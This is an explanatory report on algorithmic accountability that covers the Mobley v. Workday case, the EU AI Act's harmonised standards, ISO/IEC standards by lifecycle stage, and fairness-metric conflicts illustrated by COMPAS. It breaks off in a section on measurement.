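# Algorithmic accountability: why no single standard covers the whole AI lifecycle

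## What is algorithmic accountability, and what would a standard for it have to do?

Algorithmic accountability is the duty of those who make or use an algorithmic system to explain and justify their conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. An algorithm is a sequence of computational steps that turns an input into an output. Banks use algorithms to decide on loans, hospitals to recommend treatments and employers to sort job applications. Many newer systems use machine learning, in which the software works out its own rules from large sets of past examples, and even its programmers may not know exactly how it reached a result. Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, recalls that early writers saw a "responsibility gap" in such systems because nobody could answer for a decision that nobody understood. By her account, more recent writers have mostly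 turned to building accountability in practice anyway. People still choose the data, the purpose and when to release the system, and a court or a regulator can ask them about those choices.

Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, an American company that sells human-resources software, is a case where it was unclear whom to ask. Mobley is African American, over forty, has a degree in finance and suffers from anxiety and depression. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) summarises his complaint. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen candidates with Workday's tools, and got none of them. He applied for a customer-service job at Unum at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. He also applied for a post at Hewlett Packard whose requirements,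 he says, matched those of the contract job he already had there.

If anyone owes Mobley an explanation, it could be the employer that rejected him or Workday, whose software may have made the decision. Workday argued that federal employment discrimination laws did not cover it because it was only a software vendor. At the hearing, the court gave Workday's lawyer a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out every graduate of historically Black colleges. The employers who buy it don't know it does this. The lawyer acknowledged that a claim of intentional discrimination could succeed only if an employer knew what was happening. The court observed that nobody would then seem to be liable for intentional discrimination. It let the federal claims proceed on the theory that employers had delegated their traditional job of rejecting candidates to Workday, which would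 make Workday their agent.

In June 2026, according to lawyers on *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, the same court let most of a later version of the complaint stand and accepted that an employer's agent can be directly liable under California law for its own discrimination. That ruling did not decide the merits either, so the claim that the software discriminated was still an unproven allegation more than three years into the case.

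### Actor and forum

Most writers on algorithms start from a definition of accountability in Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article about the institutions of the European Union rather than software. Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, thought the word had become a catch-all for good intentions, and he proposed limiting it to one kind of social relation, between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or organisation, must explain and justify what it did. The forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

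Bovens says the actor "may" face consequences, meaning that consequences must be possible but nobody has to impose them. That possibility separates being held to account from volunteering information. The consequences don't have to be fines. Ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone, yet they often secure redress, and a televised hearing can end a career without any formal penalty. Giving an account usually has three stages: the actor reports on its conduct, the forum questions the actor about the report, and the forum passes judgment.

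Before he sued, Mobley had a collection of rejection emails and could complain about them, but a complaint that the other side is free to ignore is not accountability in Bovens's sense. The lawsuit supplied a forum, and Workday argued, in effect, that it was not an actor that had to answer there. Johnson sees a weakness in Bovens's definition here, because she reads it as describing settled practices, in which both sides already believe that the actor owes an explanation. Taken strictly, the definition would let an actor escape accountability by denying that duty. She prefers to treat such disputes as signs of a practice still forming, in which demanding an explanation can help establish that one is owed. The Workday litigation fits her description fairly well.

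Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *A relationship and not a thing*, argue that accountability exists only between people: developers, regulators and those whom the system affects. They therefore object to speaking about "accountable algorithms" as if accountability were a feature that engineers could install. They include the public as a third party because a regulator dealing only with a developer tends to drift towards the developer's priorities. The public can then challenge the regulator's judgements, usually in court.

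A single standard would run into what Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. Public bodies answer to elected politicians, courts, auditors, professional peers and interest groups, and these forums want different information and apply different criteria. A company that sells hiring software is in a similar position. A judge may ask whether the tool discriminates, while a customer may care more about whether it finds good staff, so an account that satisfies one of them can be useless to the other.

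In everyday speech, people often use "responsibility", "liability" and "transparency" to mean accountability. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 183 publications, uses "responsibility" for obligations defined in advance. For example, an engineer is responsible for testing a model, and accountability begins when someone asks her whether and how she tested it. The survey treats liability, meaning legal responsibility with sanctions for misconduct, as one part of accountability. This agrees with Bovens, who counts courts as only one type of forum.

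Transparency does not guarantee accountability, though it is the most tempting substitute for it. It gives a forum material to work with but does not require that a forum exist. If Workday published its source code, Mobley would have more to read, but nobody would have to answer his questions. Johnson adds that disclosure always involves decisions about what to leave out. Metcalf and colleagues point out that the developers of algorithmic systems make most of those decisions because they write most of the documentation.

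### What there is to answer for

Kowald and colleagues divide the life of an AI system into design, development and deployment, and an actor has different things to explain in each.

The design stage covers understanding the problem, setting requirements and planning which data to collect. The designers of a hiring tool must be able to explain why a machine should reject applicants at all, what they considered a good candidate, and why they expected the chosen data to identify one. Some of Mobley's allegations concern this stage, since he claims that the tools' design reflects employers' biases and that the training data were also biased.

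During development, engineers build, evaluate and document the model. They have to answer for how they trained it, which tests they ran and on whom, what the results were, and whether they released the system despite poor results.

Deployment begins when an organisation puts the model to work, and includes monitoring and updating it for as long as it runs. An employer must account for which applicants it screens, who reviews the rejections, and whether anyone can overturn one. Every update reopens questions the developers may have thought settled. Retiring the model also belongs in this stage, although Kowald and colleagues do not list it. Mobley's applications go back to 2017, and a court examining why the software rejected him in that year will need records of a version that may no longer exist.

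### Standards, methods, metrics and vague terms

A technical standard is a document, agreed by a standards body, that sets requirements or gives guidance. A method is a repeatable procedure for doing or checking something, such as comparing how often a tool advances men and women. A metric is a defined quantity that someone uses to judge a property of the system. One example is the false positive rate, which for a hiring tool would be the share of unsuitable candidates whom it passes anyway. A vague legal term is a word in a law whose application to a given case is uncertain. "Appropriate" is a typical one. (Lawyers sometimes call such open-ended wording a "standard" too, which causes endless confusion.)

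A law, a standard, a method and a metric can each build on the one before. Suppose a law requires a "meaningful" explanation for a rejected applicant. A standard might list what the explanation must contain. The method might be to give explanations to a sample of applicants and question them afterwards, and the metric might be the share who can correctly state why the company turned them down. A flaw at any step undermines the result. For example, the metric may be easy to calculate but have little to do with what a judge will take "meaningful" to mean.

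The strength of the links depends on the property. Kowald and colleagues find well-established metrics and tests for accuracy and robustness, but say ethical, legal and cultural matters need more nuanced assessment. To rate accountability itself, they borrow an "accountability cube" from the public administration scholars Gijs Jan Brandsma and Thomas Schillemans. Its three dimensions are how much information the forum gets, how intensively the parties discuss it, and how many opportunities there are to impose consequences. Kowald and colleagues note that the weight of each dimension can vary with the context, so two competent assessors could presumably score the same company differently.

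### The vocabulary of the AI Act

The EU published its AI Act in its Official Journal on 12 July 2024, the day of the first Workday ruling described above. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, sets out the Act's structure and dates. The Act bans some practices and places its strictest remaining requirements on high-risk systems, which are those that can seriously threaten health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists software that sorts CVs for recruitment as one example. The high-risk rules apply to uses of this kind from 2 December 2027.

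The Act assigns duties mainly to providers and deployers, and the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, reproduces its definitions of both. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal purposes. If Mobley had applied for jobs in Europe, Workday would probably have been the provider and each employer a deployer.

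In that case he could also ask the employer for an explanation. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person whom a decision based on such a system significantly harms can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The deployer, here the employer, must provide them, even though the vendor probably knows far more about how the software works.

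A harmonised standard is a European standard that the standards bodies write at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Its attraction is the presumption of conformity. Once the Commission has cited the standard in the Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system which follows it meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this "shifts the regulatory burden of proof" to public authorities, who must then show that the system does not conform. Following the standard is voluntary, but a company that does so no longer has to guess what the Act requires on those points.

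One limit of the presumption matters for Mobley's question. In the 2024 wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 40* applies the presumption to the requirements for high-risk systems and to certain obligations for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The right to an explanation is in another chapter, so a European employer could buy software that conforms to every harmonised standard and still not know whether its explanation to a rejected applicant was "meaningful" enough.

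### The claim from 2024

In their survey, Kowald and colleagues quote Florian Cech, who proposed a framework for assessing algorithmic accountability in 2021 and called it a multifaceted and context-sensitive challenge. They claim that standards, standardised methods and metrics are still incomplete across the lifecycle and so give organisations too little legal security. They add that vague terms leave those who must follow the rules unsure what the rules mean. As a result, they write, "organizations are unable to implement sufficient accountability mechanisms".

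Each part of this claim needs its own test, because one could be true and another false. Standards could be complete for every phase while the law remained vague. Or standards could be incomplete and the law vague, and organisations could still manage by choosing a reasonable reading of the law and documenting their reasons.

The survey's date matters most for the complaint about standards, because the AI Act was then new and had no harmonised standards. According to the European Parliament, the standards bodies published the first one in October 2026, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems. The rest were still in development, and a published standard does not create a presumption of conformity until the Commission has reviewed and cited it.

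The conclusion about organisations is the boldest and has the least support. Kowald and colleagues cite no study of organisations that tried and failed, and "sufficient" is the kind of word they complain about. Their discussion of the cube also allows for a different outcome, since it accepts that accountability can be high where people widely follow clear standards that are not legally binding. The Workday case gives some further reason for doubt, because a court is calling a software company to account under discrimination laws from the 1960s and later, without any AI standard. But a lawsuit imposes accountability from outside and after the fact, whereas Kowald and colleagues mean the mechanisms an organisation builds internally, ideally before anyone has a reason to sue. A slow court case is weak evidence that companies know how to build those mechanisms.

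To remove the whole difficulty, a standard would have to cover every phase, because a rejected applicant cannot tell whether the fault lay in the training data or in a cut-off score that the employer chose. It would need criteria that different auditors could check with the same result. Those criteria would have to remain valid from one use to the next, and Kowald and colleagues warn that an algorithm audited in one context can fail the requirements in another. The standard would also have to name who is responsible for each duty. Otherwise, as in the court's hypothetical, a vendor could know about the discrimination without being liable, while the employers who could be liable do not know about it.

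One document may not be able to do all of this. A criterion precise enough for two auditors to agree on, such as a fixed ratio between the rates at which a tool selects men and women, may make sense for hiring but very little sense for diagnosing cancer. A criterion loose enough to suit both would leave the auditors arguing about what "appropriate" means.

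## What do existing standards and tools cover at each stage of the lifecycle?

Standards bodies have divided the subject among dozens of documents. Most of the international ones come from SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). In Europe, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up their own AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. As of July 2026, SC 42 had published 44 standards and had 48 in progress, while JTC 21 had published 18 and had 35 in progress, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's official quality portal, Portail Qualité.

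The totals are a poor guide to coverage. JTC 21 adopts some international standards as European ones, so the two lists overlap. It has also published a report on environmentally sustainable AI and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, neither of which would much help an auditor examining a hiring tool. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), a CEN-CENELEC notice dated 30 July, presents EN 18286, on quality management, as the first standard that supports the AI Act.

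The October 2026 date that the European Parliament gives for EN 18286 is when the standard gained legal effect. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission's decision on it appeared in the Official Journal. Providers that follow EN 18286 now have a presumption of conformity for the quality management requirements it covers, but not for the other requirements, whose standards are unfinished.

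Much of the rest exists only in draft and could still change. ISO numbers its stages from 00, for a preliminary idea, to 60, for publication. National bodies comment on the text at stage 40, the enquiry. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that in Europe, people outside the standards organisations can also comment during a public enquiry. Before that point, outsiders see little. A contributor to the AI Standards Hub, a website about AI standardisation, wrote that a clear picture of the European work had required "insider access to committee meetings" or a patient reading of minutes. Even a public draft can cost money. The German standards body DIN sells the ISO/IEC draft on human oversight from €74.40, so a rejected applicant may have to pay to find out what the vendor should have done.

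The table lists the main documents by the stage where they matter most. This is partly a matter of judgement, since a risk assessment, for example, should continue for as long as the system runs. Draft statuses are as of July 2026, and "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

| Stage | Published | In draft | Question left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | ISO/IEC 42005, impact assessment (guidance); ISO/IEC 23894, risk management (guidance) | prEN 18228, risk management; European report on fundamental-rights impact assessment | When should an organisation decide not to build the system? |
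| Development | ISO/IEC 5259, data quality; ISO/IEC 24029, robustness of neural networks; ISO/IEC TS 12791, treatment of bias; ISO/IEC TS 6254, explainability | ISO/IEC 42119, testing; ISO/IEC 4213, performance measurement; prEN 18283, bias; prEN 18284, datasets; prEN 18282, cybersecurity | Which test result is good enough for this use? |
| Deployment | ISO/IEC 8183, handling of data up to decommissioning | ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1, logging; ISO/IEC 42105 and prEN 18229-3, human oversight; ISO/IEC 25870, incident reports | What must the organisation that uses the system do every day? |
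| All stages | ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286, management of the organisation; ISO/IEC 12792, types of transparency information | prEN 18229-2, transparency; prEN 18285, conformity assessment | Does a well-run organisation produce an acceptable system? |

### Design

ISO/IEC 42005, *AI system impact assessment* (2025), is the most useful published document for the earliest decisions. It gives guidance on how and when to assess a system's effects on individuals and society, and how to document the result. A vendor of hiring software could use it to record, before training a model, whom a wrong rejection would harm and how badly. iTeh Standards' catalogue page *CEN/CLC/JTC 21* also describes guidance on managing AI risks in organisations, which matches ISO/IEC 23894. Both documents only give guidance, so a company can follow them, find serious risks and still proceed.

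JTC 21 is drafting a risk management standard with an accompanying checklist, and a technical report on impact assessment in the context of EU fundamental rights. The technical report did not yet have a number in July.

The European Commission's notice of 16 November 2026, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, presents a draft questionnaire on which anyone may comment until 15 January 2027. Certain deployers of high-risk systems will have to complete the final version before they start using a system, and send the results to the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act. This duty starts in December 2027, together with the Act's rules for hiring tools.

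Unlike guidance, the template will bind those deployers, although it is not a standard. But by the time a deployer fills it in, the provider has usually chosen the purpose, data and model, so a bad result may prevent a purchase without changing the product's design.

None of these documents specifies what a hiring tool should look for. An auditor can use a data-quality standard to check whether the records of past employees are complete and correctly labelled, but not whether past employees are a sensible model for future ones. That is a judgement about the business and fairness, and the auditor would need some other authority for it.

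### Development

More standards are available for checking how a vendor built its model. The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for machine learning. ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks, meaning how well they perform when their inputs change. TS 12791 describes techniques for reducing unwanted bias, and TS 6254 describes ways to explain a model's results.

These documents are narrower in scope than their titles suggest. TS 12791 applies to machine learning that performs classification, such as labelling an applicant "advance" or "reject", or regression, which predicts a number. It covers a tool that scores CVs, but probably not the paragraphs a chatbot writes about applicants it has interviewed. In July 2026, SC 42 was still drafting two documents on generative AI, one with guidance on risks and the other on the quality of outputs, although companies had been selling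 generative systems for years.

Testing standards are less settled than an auditor might expect. The 42119 series on testing AI and the standard on measuring the performance of classification and recommendation systems were still under development. JTC 21 and SC 42 were also working on separate evaluation methods for computer vision and for language processing. European drafts on bias, datasets and cybersecurity will add requirements where the present international documents often describe techniques.

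Even a complete set of test methods would not determine the pass mark. Two laboratories could follow the same procedure, agree that a tool wrongly rejects 8 per cent of suitable applicants, and still not know whether that rate is acceptable.

### Deployment

Portail Qualité lists the fewest published standards for the period when the system affects people. Standards for logging, human oversight and incident reporting were all in progress in July 2026, but the site lists no published standard devoted to any of them.

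The ISO/IEC and European drafts on human oversight differ in content and intended users. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* offers guidance to organisations of every type. It entered the enquiry stage on 24 November 2025, the comment period ended in February 2026, and the document was still in development that July. The European draft, Part 3 of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, contains requirements as well as guidance, but CEN-CENELEC intends it mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service.

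An employer that only buys a hiring tool is therefore not its main reader. The vendor may have to supply a button that lets a recruiter overturn a rejection, but it depends on the employer how much time the recruiter has for each file and whether her manager discourages her from using the button. ISO has registered a project on requirements for teamwork between people and machines when AI systems are in use, which might eventually cover such questions. The project is at stage 20.00, which means a committee has only just added it to its programme.

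For incident reporting, SC 42 is drafting a list of the data elements that a report should contain, and ETUC noted in December 2025 that the Commission was preparing guidance on reporting serious incidents. A common format would let a regulator compare complaints about different vendors, but it would not help if nobody recognised the incident. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects an applicant produces no crash or error message, and the applicant, who could report the mistake, usually sees only a rejection email.

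ISO/IEC 8183 describes how to handle data from acquisition to decommissioning, which helps someone deleting or archiving data at the end of a system's life. But a case like Mobley's may also depend on the old model, its settings and the employer's cut-off score.

Among the documents that an organisation can already use, development has the best coverage. A simple count overstates this lead, because management standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 apply to all stages, though only at the level of the organisation. The lead may also shrink, since several of the most important drafts concern logs, oversight and incidents. Engineers have to build logging during development, but it becomes useful later, so counting it under development would hide much of the progress on deployment. The gap in early design looks harder to close, because the decision to build a system at all involves interests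 that a technical committee has no mandate to weigh.

### Whose risk is it?

A standard can cover the right stage of the lifecycle without protecting the people it should. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 policy brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), found that existing international standards tended to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI. The AI Act, by contrast, is meant to protect the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals.

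The difference can reverse the result of a risk assessment. Suppose an employer receives 5,000 applications for 50 posts. A thousand of the applicants are suitable, and half of those are over forty. The hiring tool wrongly rejects 200 suitable people, 150 of them over forty.

An assessor whose job is to protect the employer's objectives would first ask whether the company can still fill its posts. It easily can, because 800 suitable candidates remain, or 16 for each post. She would also consider the risk of a lawsuit. But she might call one unlikely, because applicants rarely learn why a company rejected them, and a contract clause could make the vendor pay for it anyway. She could reasonably record the risk as low.

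An assessor protecting the applicants would reach a different conclusion from the same figures. The tool rejects 30 per cent of suitable applicants over forty and 10 per cent of suitable younger ones. Having 16 candidates left for each post doesn't help the suitable applicants who were rejected, and neither does the contract, which only moves money between two companies. This assessor would want the vendor to correct the model, or the employer to have people review the rejections. Secrecy lowers the employer's risk by making a lawsuit less likely, but it raises the applicants' risk because they cannot challenge a mistake they don't know about.

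A company can adopt fairness to applicants as one of its objectives, and many say they have. An assessment under an organisation-centred standard would then take the 150 people into account, but only because the company had chosen that objective.

The JRC's finding is now two years old and no longer describes all international standards. ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, addresses effects on individuals and society. Because it offers guidance, it narrows the gap with the AI Act more in purpose than in legal force. The European Commission still cites ISO/IEC 42001 as an example of a standard whose goals do not match the Act's, which is why it requested EN 18286.

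### What the JRC asked for

The JRC wanted the new European standards to have six qualities. They should prioritise risks to people's health, safety and rights. They should set requirements for AI systems as products, from the first idea to monitoring and updates after release, because most international standards deal with how organisations work. The requirements should be clear and prescriptive enough to verify, and the JRC points out that a document containing only recommendations cannot give a presumption of conformity. The standards should apply across sectors and types of system, with more specific rules where necessary. They should keep up with the state of the art, including for high-risk systems that contain a general-purpose model. They should also fit together and spell out the trade-offs between requirements.

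The Commission requested standards in ten areas: risk management, data, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. These standards face the same trade-off between precision and breadth that a single standard would. The JRC partly acknowledges this in its brief, accepting that in five of the areas (record keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity) a standard may be unable to prescribe everything in advance for every system.

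It proposes that standards regulate how providers make these choices. A standard for accuracy would give criteria for choosing the metric and threshold instead of naming them, and would require the provider to document the evidence that the choice was "demonstrably appropriate and effective". This is sensible engineering practice, and it gives a forum evidence to question. But it also repeats the word "appropriate" in the document that was supposed to explain what the law meant by it. Much then depends on how specific the criteria are, and on whether an auditor may reject a provider's reasons or only check that the provider has written some down.

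### Methods and tools

Researchers, companies and public bodies have published hundreds of tools for doing what standards require, including questionnaires, software that measures bias and templates for describing a model. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) sorts 226 of them by the people whose work they address and by lifecycle stage.

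To find tools, the researchers searched two databases of academic papers using many combinations of terms and took the first 100 results for each combination. Removing duplicates left 1,313 papers. They added the tools listed in five earlier reviews, then dropped works that offered only principles, suited only one type of model or did not make clear who should use them. Two of the researchers independently labelled a small sample to check that they applied the categories the same way, and their agreement was high (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88 for stages and 0.82 for roles, where 1 is perfect agreement).

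The result is a grid with nine stages and six roles. Kuehnert and colleagues also recorded whether each tool's own documentation mentioned any validation, meaning a check that people could use the tool or that it worked. Only 82 tools, or 36.3 per cent, passed that test. (The paper gives the number without validation as 151, but its percentages imply 144.)

The 82 validated tools mostly address development. About 60 per cent address statistical modelling and half address data collection. Only 17 per cent address the value proposition, the researchers' term for the early question of whether an AI system would be an improvement at all. The figures are 23 per cent for deployment and 27 per cent for monitoring. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because a tool can count towards several stages.

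The imbalance between roles is larger. Developers' work features in 78 per cent of the validated tools, and organisational leaders' work in 18 per cent. End-users, such as a recruiter who reads the software's scores, feature in 11 per cent, and affected communities in 10 per cent.

No validated tool helps end-users at the value-proposition stage, which leaves one cell of the grid empty. For example, a recruiter who suspects that her department doesn't need the software has no validated method for making that case before her employer buys it. Affected communities have one tool at that stage, Microsoft's Community Jury, in which members of the public discuss a proposed technology.

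The grid has 53 of its 54 cells filled, which may make the field's coverage look better than it is. Model Cards, a template for briefly describing a model's purpose and performance, appears in five cells of the researchers' table of examples. Many of the tools available to affected people concern monitoring, so they help only after release. One is a browser extension that shows people who may be targeting them with political advertisements.

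Some of the tilt towards development may come from the method. Kuehnert and colleagues classified tools by the stage they address, even if people use them at another one. For instance, they count a model card under statistical modelling, although a customer reads it after release. Classifying tools by when they are used would probably move some towards deployment. They also excluded tools meant for governments and policymakers, so a regulator's own methods for inspecting systems in use would not appear. These choices probably do not explain the whole difference, though, since published standards also tilt towards development. Kuehnert and colleagues say that an earlier review by Ojewale and colleagues, which concentrated on audit tools, had already found the emphasis on technical tools. They also cite it as observing that many such tools show no obvious sign that practitioners or affected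 people were consulted.

The shortage after release matters because a fair model does not guarantee fair decisions. Kuehnert and colleagues cite research by Lingwei Cheng and Alexandra Chouldechova on an American child-abuse hotline, where staff used an algorithm to help decide which reports to investigate. Different workers made different decisions from the same output, and senior workers were more likely to pass a report on for investigation. Software that checks the model for bias would not detect these differences.

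Only two of the validated tools, the US Government Accountability Office's accountability framework for auditors and Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist, cover all nine stages. Both consist largely of questions for people to discuss. They cover every stage by leaving the answers to whoever applies them, much as the JRC's general requirements would.

### Missing, optional or uncheckable

When an organisation finds no answer in a standard, the cause may be any of three different gaps, and they need different remedies.

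In July 2026, there was no finished standard for logging or incident reporting. There are also no harmonised standards for general-purpose models, and the Commission had not requested any by October. Committees can fill these gaps by finishing their drafts, and organisations that keep good records in the meantime will probably adapt more easily.

In other cases the document exists but only gives advice. ISO/IEC 42005 does this, as will 42105 on human oversight when ISO and IEC publish it. An auditor can note that a company ignored a recommendation but cannot fail the company for that alone. CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, a technical report in preparation, will explain how the harmonised standards relate to one another, without setting requirements or giving guidance. Turning advice into a requirement takes no new science, but committee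 members have to agree to be bound by it, and they may resist for good or bad reasons.

The most awkward gap arises when a document contains a requirement but nobody can reliably check whether a company has met it. Under the JRC's proposals, for example, the information supplied with a high-risk system should be "comprehensive, meaningful, accessible and understandable for its intended audience". An auditor could use ISO/IEC 12792, which defines types of transparency information, to confirm that a vendor's manual includes every relevant item. To find out whether recruiters understand the manual, the auditor would have to test some of them and would need a pass mark for the test.

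That evidence has to come from tests rather than a committee vote, and the record of the 226 tools suggests that people seldom run them. Even a tool classed as "validated" may have had very little testing, because Kuehnert and colleagues accepted hypothetical case studies as validation. Model Cards, for example, offered two. Later research found that the cards' emphasis on accuracy led people to overlook other harms that may matter more to affected communities, whom the cards were also supposed to serve.

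## Why can no single metric show that a system meets its obligations?

Accuracy is the share of a tool's predictions that turn out to be right, and it gives no hint of who pays for the wrong ones. Suppose a warehouse company buys software that predicts which applicants would quit within a year. It plans to reject everyone the software flags, but first it runs a test. It hires 2,000 applicants regardless of the predictions and counts who has left twelve months later. (Few employers would pay for such a test. Without one, though, nobody can know whether a rejected applicant would have stayed.)

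Four quantities describe the outcome for any group of these workers:

- Prevalence (p) is the share of the group who quit.
- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who quit.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of quitters whom the software failed to flag.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people who stayed but whom the software had flagged.

A "positive" here is a person who quits, so a false positive is a reliable worker whom the company would have turned away.

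Any three of these quantities determine the fourth. A group of N people contains p × N quitters, and the software catches a share (1 − FNR) of them. For each quitter it catches, it also flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people who would have stayed. At a PPV of 80 per cent, that means one wrong flag for every four right ones. Multiplying these terms gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the (1 − p) × N people who stayed gives the false positive rate:

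FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this identity to show that two reasonable ideas of fairness conflict. Predictive parity requires that a flag be equally likely to be right in every group. Error rate balance requires that every group have the same FPR and FNR.

Say the 2,000 workers belong to two groups of equal size. Half of group A quit, but only a fifth of group B did. The software has a PPV of 80 per cent and an FNR of 20 per cent for both groups.

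| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Quit, and the software flagged them | 400 | 160 |
| Quit, and the software missed them | 100 | 40 |
| Stayed, but the software flagged them | 100 | 40 |
| Stayed, and the software passed them | 400 | 760 |
| PPV | 400 of 500 = 80% | 160 of 200 = 80% |
| FNR | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 200 = 20% |
| FPR | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 800 = 5% |

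A flag is equally likely to be correct in either group, but a reliable worker in group A is four times as likely as one in group B to lose the job by mistake.

Every way of closing that gap has a drawback. The vendor could keep the PPV at 80 per cent and flag far fewer people in group A, but to bring the FPR there down to 5 per cent it would have to miss 400 of the 500 quitters. If it knew how, it could improve the software for group A alone until only 25 reliable workers were wrongly flagged, but a flag would then be right 94 per cent of the time in group A and 80 per cent in group B. Or it could flag another 120 reliable people in group B, which would make the two FPRs equal without helping anybody.

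Chouldechova showed that an imperfect tool cannot have the same PPV, FPR and FNR in two groups whose prevalence differs. The conflict disappears if prevalence is equal or prediction is perfect. Strictly, it also disappears if the tool never flags anyone wrongly, even if it misses some quitters, because its FPR is then zero in every group. The differences can also be small. With prevalences of 21 and 20 per cent, the warehouse software would have FPRs of 5.3 and 5 per cent, a difference few people would go to court over. Because the identity is arithmetic, it applies equally to a manager who predicts by intuition.

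Other definitions of fairness add conflicts. Statistical parity requires a tool to flag the same share of each group, and the warehouse software fails this test because it flags 50 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other. Chouldechova thinks this criterion suits employment, where a law may call for equal selection rates, but finds it hard to justify for predicting crime. The impact ratio that New York City uses in audits of hiring software also compares selection rates between groups.

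### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became famous through COMPAS, software from the American company Northpointe that rates defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how the non-profit newsroom tested the scores in 2016. Its reporters obtained two years of scores through a public records request, matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth, and checked who had a new arrest within two years. They counted every score above 4 as "higher risk" because Northpointe's guide says supervising agencies take more interest in medium and high scores.

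| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| No new arrest, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Prevalence | 51% | 39% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |
| FNR | 28% | 48% |
| FPR | 45% | 23% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a higher-risk score, and white defendants who reoffended had a low score more often than Black defendants who reoffended.

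Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally" rejected that conclusion. The company argued that the right test was predictive parity, which requires a higher-risk score to imply the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Chouldechova confirmed that COMPAS roughly passes this test at every cut-off from 4 upwards, but found that the error rates remained unbalanced at all of them.

Both sides had a serious argument. If the same score meant a 60 per cent risk for defendants of one race and 40 per cent for those of another, a judge would have to know a defendant's race to interpret it. But a man who will not reoffend does not deserve a greater chance of detention just because police arrest other people of his race more often.

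They also had much the same numbers, since ProPublica itself reported the PPVs of 63 and 59 per cent. Most of the gap in false positive rates follows from the difference in prevalence. If white defendants had had the same PPV and FNR as Black defendants, their FPR would have been about 27 per cent by the identity, still far below the 45 per cent for Black defendants.

The racial disparity remained when ProPublica used a higher cut-off for "higher risk", which some critics thought it had set too low. When the reporters counted only scores of 8 and above, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to get a false high-risk rating. ProPublica also ran a regression that controlled for prior crimes, later reoffending, age and gender, and found that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score. The identity doesn't account for this finding, whose validity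 depends on the statistical model behind it.

The data also have problems. ProPublica checked a random sample of 400 matches between scores and criminal records and found that 3.75 per cent were wrong. Barenstein (2019) reported in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* an important problem in the two-year reoffending files, which many other researchers had reused. Correcting the data can change the rates in the table, but the conflict remains as long as prevalence differs between the groups.

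How much the imbalance matters depends on what a court does with the score. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which high-risk defendants get the maximum penalty and everyone else gets the minimum. Among people who don't reoffend, the difference in average penalty between the two groups equals the gap between the penalties multiplied by the gap between the false positive rates (FPRs). With ProPublica's figures and penalties ten months apart, Black defendants who don't reoffend would serve about two months longer on average than their white counterparts. If a high score led to extra support instead, the same false positives might be a benefit.

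Masaar, an Egyptian group that works on technology and law, attributes the dispute partly to the lack of a standard definition of algorithmic bias. A standard could have specified which figure Northpointe should publish, but whichever definition it adopted, its committee would have settled the argument by vote, and the disparity that concerned the losing side would have remained. Masaar's complaint that nobody had a way to hold the company to account is stronger. Northpointe answered ProPublica publicly and at length, but neither readers nor the academics who joined in had the authority to rule on its answer.

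### Reliable numbers that measure the wrong thing

The argument so far has assumed that the counts measure the right thing. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, question that assumption using ideas from psychology and the social sciences. They describe risk, need, merit and fairness as constructs, which nobody can observe directly. A researcher has to infer them from something observable, such as arrests or spending, and the inference can be wrong even when every figure is correct.

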